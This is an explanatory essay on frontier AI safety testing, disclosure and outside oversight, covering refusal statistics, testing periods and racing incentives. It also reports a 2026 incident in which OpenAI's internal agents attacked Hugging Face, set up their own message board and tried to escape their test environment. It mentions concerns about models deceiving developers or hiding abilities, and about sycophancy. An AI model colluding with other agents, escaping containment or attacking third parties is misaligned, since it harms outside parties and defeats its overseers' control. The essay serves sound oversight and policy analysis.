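| Model | Accuracy on dangerous chemistry | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same knowledge, but GPT-4o was far more willing to help, so a company that reported only their knowledge would make them look equally risky. If it reported only refusals, o1 would look like the two weaker models, even though a thief who got past its safeguards would gain more from it than from them. The percentages are rough because they are based on 39 requests, and Bowen and colleagues say they are not a definitive safety assessment.

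Bowen and colleagues argue that refusal rates on today's harmless model help predict whether the same safeguards will hold on a later, more dangerous one. This is a good reason to test refusals even when a company can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and so arguably has no need to show that the model would refuse to use it. Such tests are less urgent, though, than finding out what a dangerous model will do.

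Their review supports Adler's general complaint about thin reporting, but it ranks the companies differently than his criticisms alone might suggest. It ranked OpenAI highest because the company published detailed results on o1 from both before and after safeguards were added. Google had reported only that Gemini 1.5 refused more often than earlier models, but gave no rates. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without defining the term, and had not reported results for the finished models. By this standard, xAI's late card for Grok 4 was better than some earlier reports from its rivals, because it gave results both with and without safeguards.

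In 2026, Adler raised a similar problem about undefined terms. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned "professional red-teamers", people who attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses. Adler asked whether "professional" meant anything more than paid. To him the phrase suggested elite, full-time specialists at a firm with high training and standards. If Anthropic meant only paid testers, he worried that it was inadvertently leading readers to overestimate how thorough the testing was, since even paid testers may be less creative and persistent than a determined attacker.

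His question isn't evidence that the testing was poor, but the answer affects how to interpret the result. If ten specialists fail to break a safeguard in a month, that is much stronger evidence that it works than if ten casual contractors fail in an afternoon. Anthropic could answer him in a sentence or two by saying who the testers were and how long they worked.

### Newer reports

xAI has changed the most. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, the company stated that it had evaluated the model's safety-relevant behaviour before release, something it had left the public to guess about Grok 4 two months earlier. In December it published xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it says complies with California's new transparency law, so some of the improvement may be due to legal pressure.

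OpenAI has had more to explain in its reports as its models have become more dangerous. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) identifies the model as the company's first general-purpose one with safeguards for high cybersecurity capability, and tells readers which earlier model to compare it with. OpenAI never gave customers a system card with this kind of information for GPT-4.1. Because GPT-5.4 was a leading model, its card can't show whether OpenAI would now publish one for a model it considers behind the frontier.

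A more detailed report can still omit results for a version that customers can use. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) gives methods and results for each risk it covers, including cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Customers can run Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as several agents working together, but xAI tested the single agent unless it states otherwise. If several agents are better at a dangerous task, those scores will understate what customers can do with the product.

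## Testing time, common minimum rules and outside checks

A company can choose good tests and publish the results on time, but still give its testers too few days to find anything. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that this was happening at OpenAI, based on interviews with eight people familiar with the company's testing. According to the article, which Goldbach reproduced, testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some of those testing the forthcoming o3 had less than a week. One of the eight, who had worked on GPT-4, said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

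The newspaper's sources called the change "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster", and blamed OpenAI's wish to keep its lead over competitors such as China's DeepSeek, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* added that some OpenAI researchers thought the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as bioweapons. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

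OpenAI's reply is reasonable for some tests, such as a thousand multiple-choice questions that a computer can grade overnight. But automation does much less to shorten a test in which biologists work with a model for weeks to see how much it can help them. The two figures also aren't quite comparable, since six months was the whole testing period for a new kind of model and less than a week was the time some of o3's testers had. Still, people who needed two months to find GPT-4's dangerous abilities would probably have missed them if they had had only a week.

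### A minimum testing period

Adler published *A "minimum testing period" for frontier AI* on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3. He proposed that frontier models undergo safety testing for a set minimum time before release. He gave his reason in the subtitle: "When rushing wins, we all lose. Safety shouldn't put you behind."

An example shows the incentive he wants to remove. Companies A and B finish equally good models on the same day. Thorough testing takes six weeks, and a quick check takes one. The table gives each company's profit in millions of dollars, and all the numbers are invented.

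| | B tests for six weeks | B tests for one week |
|---|---|---|
| A tests for six weeks | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 60, B earns 130 |
| A tests for one week | A earns 130, B earns 60 | A earns 90, B earns 90 |

If B tests for six weeks, A earns 30 more by rushing, because it signs up customers while B is still testing. If B rushes, A still earns 30 more by rushing, because it keeps customers it would otherwise lose. B faces the same choice, so both rush and earn 90 each. That is less than the 100 each would have earned by testing properly, because both have to pay for faults they missed. A company that goes back to six weeks alone drops to 60. A rule that makes both test for six weeks brings each back to 100.

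The table leaves out the public's losses. If a model helps somebody make a weapon, most of the victims may never have used the model, so even if companies gain from rushing, they could leave everyone else worse off.

Frazier and Adler (2025) discussed the same problem that September on *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast. Adler called it "regretful racing". Each company might prefer to slow down, but it controls only its own actions, so it decides to race. He added that companies believe they would lose their influence over how AI develops if they fell behind the frontier, which gives even an executive who cares a lot about safety a reason to keep up. OpenAI's charter has a clause under which the company would stop competing and help a rival if a race became too dangerous, but Adler thought OpenAI had moved away from the outlook behind it.

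Adler said in the interview that a norm of waiting "at least a few weeks" before launch might be better, because some worthwhile tests take that long. Companies increasingly want to launch within days of finishing a system. Even a few weeks would be too short to find everything testers found in GPT-4, unless better tools and experience have made testers much faster.

A norm may also be too weak, because in the example a company that ignored it would still earn 130. Adler generally favours agreements that let each side verify the other's compliance. For a testing period, someone outside the company would need to confirm when the tests began and what the testers did. The rule would also need to define which models it covers, ideally by the objective inputs Adler recommended in Lawfare.

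Even an enforced wait wouldn't guarantee good tests, as one of Adler's own examples shows. In 2023 Anthropic published free tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Adler says OpenAI hadn't tested for it, although the industry knew about the risk. When he ran such tests, they took about an hour and cost around 20 cents. OpenAI can't have skipped them for lack of time, so a company given six more weeks might not test any better.

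The rule would therefore have to cover what happens during the wait. Adler compares AI safety testing with car crash testing, where American testers drive a car into a wall at a standard 35 miles per hour. He says some AI companies in effect test at 10 miles per hour because they don't want to know how the car would do at 35, and others skip the rollover test because they have no evidence that their car can roll over.

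A compulsory wait could also make the models worse, because companies might rush to start the wait sooner. Suppose A could improve its model with another month of work, but the six weeks begin only when it hands over a finished version. A may hand over the model early to reach the market before B. Customers would then get a version without that month's improvements, some of which might have made it safer.

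Regulators could let A keep changing the model during the six-week wait, but then some of the results would apply to a version that nobody will use. Restarting the six weeks after every change would penalize A for fixing the faults its testers found. A better rule might require a certain level of safety, so that a company gains nothing by handing over an unfinished model. But that requires an agreed way to measure safety, and none exists for many of the worst risks. Testing time is easy to measure, which is a decent argument for using it until someone finds a better standard.

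### A race to the top and a common floor

In *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* (2025), published two weeks after the testing post, Adler extended the argument to safety practices in general. "Race to the top" is Anthropic's phrase for the idea that a leading developer can pressure its rivals by showing that safety and commercial success go together.

Adler agrees that competition sometimes works this way. Customers complain when a model is unreliable, and once one company finds a fix, its rivals have to find one quickly too. But he distinguishes pressure to be safer from making sure nobody acts unsafely. He calls the second task the "adoption problem", because every relevant developer has to adopt safe enough practices. Anthropic often cites its safety framework as a success for the race to the top, but Adler points out that Meta took another 17 months to publish one. He acknowledges that,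 as far as he knows, Anthropic has never claimed the race would be enough. He wants to add minimum practices for everyone, which he calls "lifting up the floor".

Rinehart (2026) is more optimistic about competition. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, he argues that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools, the methods for making models do what people intend. That seems right for faults that customers notice, because businesses will pay for a model that follows their instructions and leave a developer whose model doesn't. But few businesses will pay extra because a developer spent six weeks checking whether its model could help someone else make a pathogen.

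So Adler could be right about the risks that matter most to him even if Rinehart is right about most of the market. Common minimum rules also most affect the least careful developer, which may be the last to respond to competition.

### Danger before release

A testing period before release doesn't prevent harm that a model causes earlier. Three months before Adler's proposal, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommended more emphasis on other measures "instead of more pre-deployment testing". METR wanted companies to forecast what their next models would be able to do and to avoid building any that their safeguards couldn't handle. It said they should at least test a model for dangerous capabilities before their own staff use it widely.

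Adler accepts much of this. In the interview he said that the riskiest moment might be when a company's engineers first use a new model to write code, possibly including the security code that keeps the model contained. He warned that if the law required tests only before public release, companies might delay both the tests and the release while the risk grew inside the company. So a minimum testing period could make things worse if lawmakers adopted it by itself. Adler has also asked companies to monitor their internal use of AI.

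The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 strengthens METR's case. OpenAI said the activity came mainly from an internal research model it never intended to release, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. A compulsory wait before release would not have applied to that model. The incident also happened during a safety evaluation, so extra weeks of testing would have helped only if OpenAI could contain the model during the tests.

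### Grading its own homework

In February 2026 Adler published the post *Don't let OpenAI grade its own homework*. A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released that month, shows how much a company can still judge for itself even when a law applies.

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the law. OpenAI had rated the model high for cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place.

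OpenAI said its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model was both highly capable at cyberattacks and able to work by itself for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown the second ability in proxy tests, which measure it indirectly, and that its internal experts agreed. The company also admitted that it had no definitive way to test for this ability.

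OpenAI may have been right at every step, but outsiders have little evidence of this beyond the company's own statements. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. An outside examiner with the power to approve or reject OpenAI's reading could have made sure this happened.

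California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires very little, since companies write their own plans. Adler would set stricter minimum requirements, including how long companies must test, which the law does not specify.

The argument returned after the Hugging Face incident in July. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for models it used internally on a large scale. The incident doesn't settle who was right about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, but it makes those safeguards look much more important.

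### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI promised a thorough review "along with external advisors" and a public technical report, in a statement quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It published the report on 26 August, the same day the outside researchers published theirs (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). According to The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI's 37-page report disclosed many details for the first time. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* quotes the company calling the incident a "warning shot" and saying that preventing another would take sustained investment in alignment, control and security.

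Adler wasn't satisfied, and called his post on the subject *OpenAI's rogue-hacking investigation leaves major questions unanswered*. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) drew up its own list of open questions:

- Why did OpenAI let the evaluation and its training continue after it found that the agents had set up a message board for themselves?
- Why did the outside investigators get only six days at its offices?
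- Why did OpenAI keep them from examining the agents' earlier attempts to get out of the test environment, or what happened after it discovered the attack?
- Why couldn't they use the internal model that was largely responsible?
- Why had OpenAI failed to preserve about 10% of the logs?

OpenAI's timeline partly answers the first question. The company says it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, stopped the cyber evaluations, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. The timeline doesn't explain why OpenAI had, according to Fortune, carried on after finding the message board.

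METR described the limits of the outside investigation in a summary reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety research group, worked at OpenAI over a total of six days and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. METR reported that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all, each of the three people would have had to get through almost 4,000 a day, even if all three had been there on all six days.

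METR also stated that, apart from the exceptions it noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is useful evidence, because METR had seen material that the public hadn't. But Senator Josh Hawley complained in a letter to Altman on 9 September that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Both statements can be true, because METR's statement was about its conclusions on the agents' behaviour, mostly in one week of July, while Hawley also wanted records of how OpenAI had handled rogue AI activity.

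More time and a wider scope would have addressed some of Fortune's questions, but no investigator can examine logs that OpenAI failed to keep. Outside checks after an incident therefore depend on record-keeping rules that were already in force.

### Outside evaluators in late 2026

In the Lawfare interview, Adler said outside checks should let people trust that an AI system is safe even if they don't trust the company that built it. He argued that this trust can't depend on personal relationships, because executives and circumstances change.

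In the summer of 2026, evaluators still depended on the goodwill of AI companies. One person interviewed in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that because companies give access to their unreleased models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this also explained the short testing windows and limited access that evaluators complain about. Voluntary arrangements can also lapse without anyone formally ending them. In 2025, JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* reported that records of the companies' voluntary testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute had "quietly fallen away" under the Trump administration.

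More access wouldn't be enough if the company could ignore the results. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* made this point about GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The outside organisations might not be able to verify that a model was safe, and OpenAI had no obligation to listen to them if they found that it wasn't. Transformer objected that a private company made the final decision, as Anthropic or any other developer could. It didn't claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous, and thought that OpenAI's updated safeguards might well hold.

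That September, in the essay-length plan *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. On 12 September Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Within weeks there was a dispute over whether OpenAI would follow through. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment, two of whom had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any confidential technology and worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR.

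OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it was still committed to using outside evaluators. The public evidence doesn't show which account of the firings is right. But Balesni's worry about METR makes sense only because OpenAI is free to end the relationship, which is the dependence on goodwill that Adler had warned about.

The White House accord of 29 September left that freedom in place. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI promised President Trump that they would "self-police" their AI development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor is close to what Adler has asked for, but the accord is voluntary, so a company that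 dislikes its auditor's findings can withdraw.

Auditors also need standards to audit against. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for regulating frontier models. The proposal was far more detailed about overriding other laws than about how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing. The institute thought most of what the proposal needed to work had yet to be built. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the American aviation regulator.

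Outside audits also need funding. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, which audited Google DeepMind's work in 2026, took no payment for the audit. AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives, although it accepts credits for using their models. Free audits are unlikely to cover a whole industry, and AVERI's Miles Brundage has suggested a pooled industry fund, or a rule that companies "can pay but not select" their auditors. That rule would help with the problem the evaluator described to Axios, because an auditor the company didn't choose has less reason to please it.
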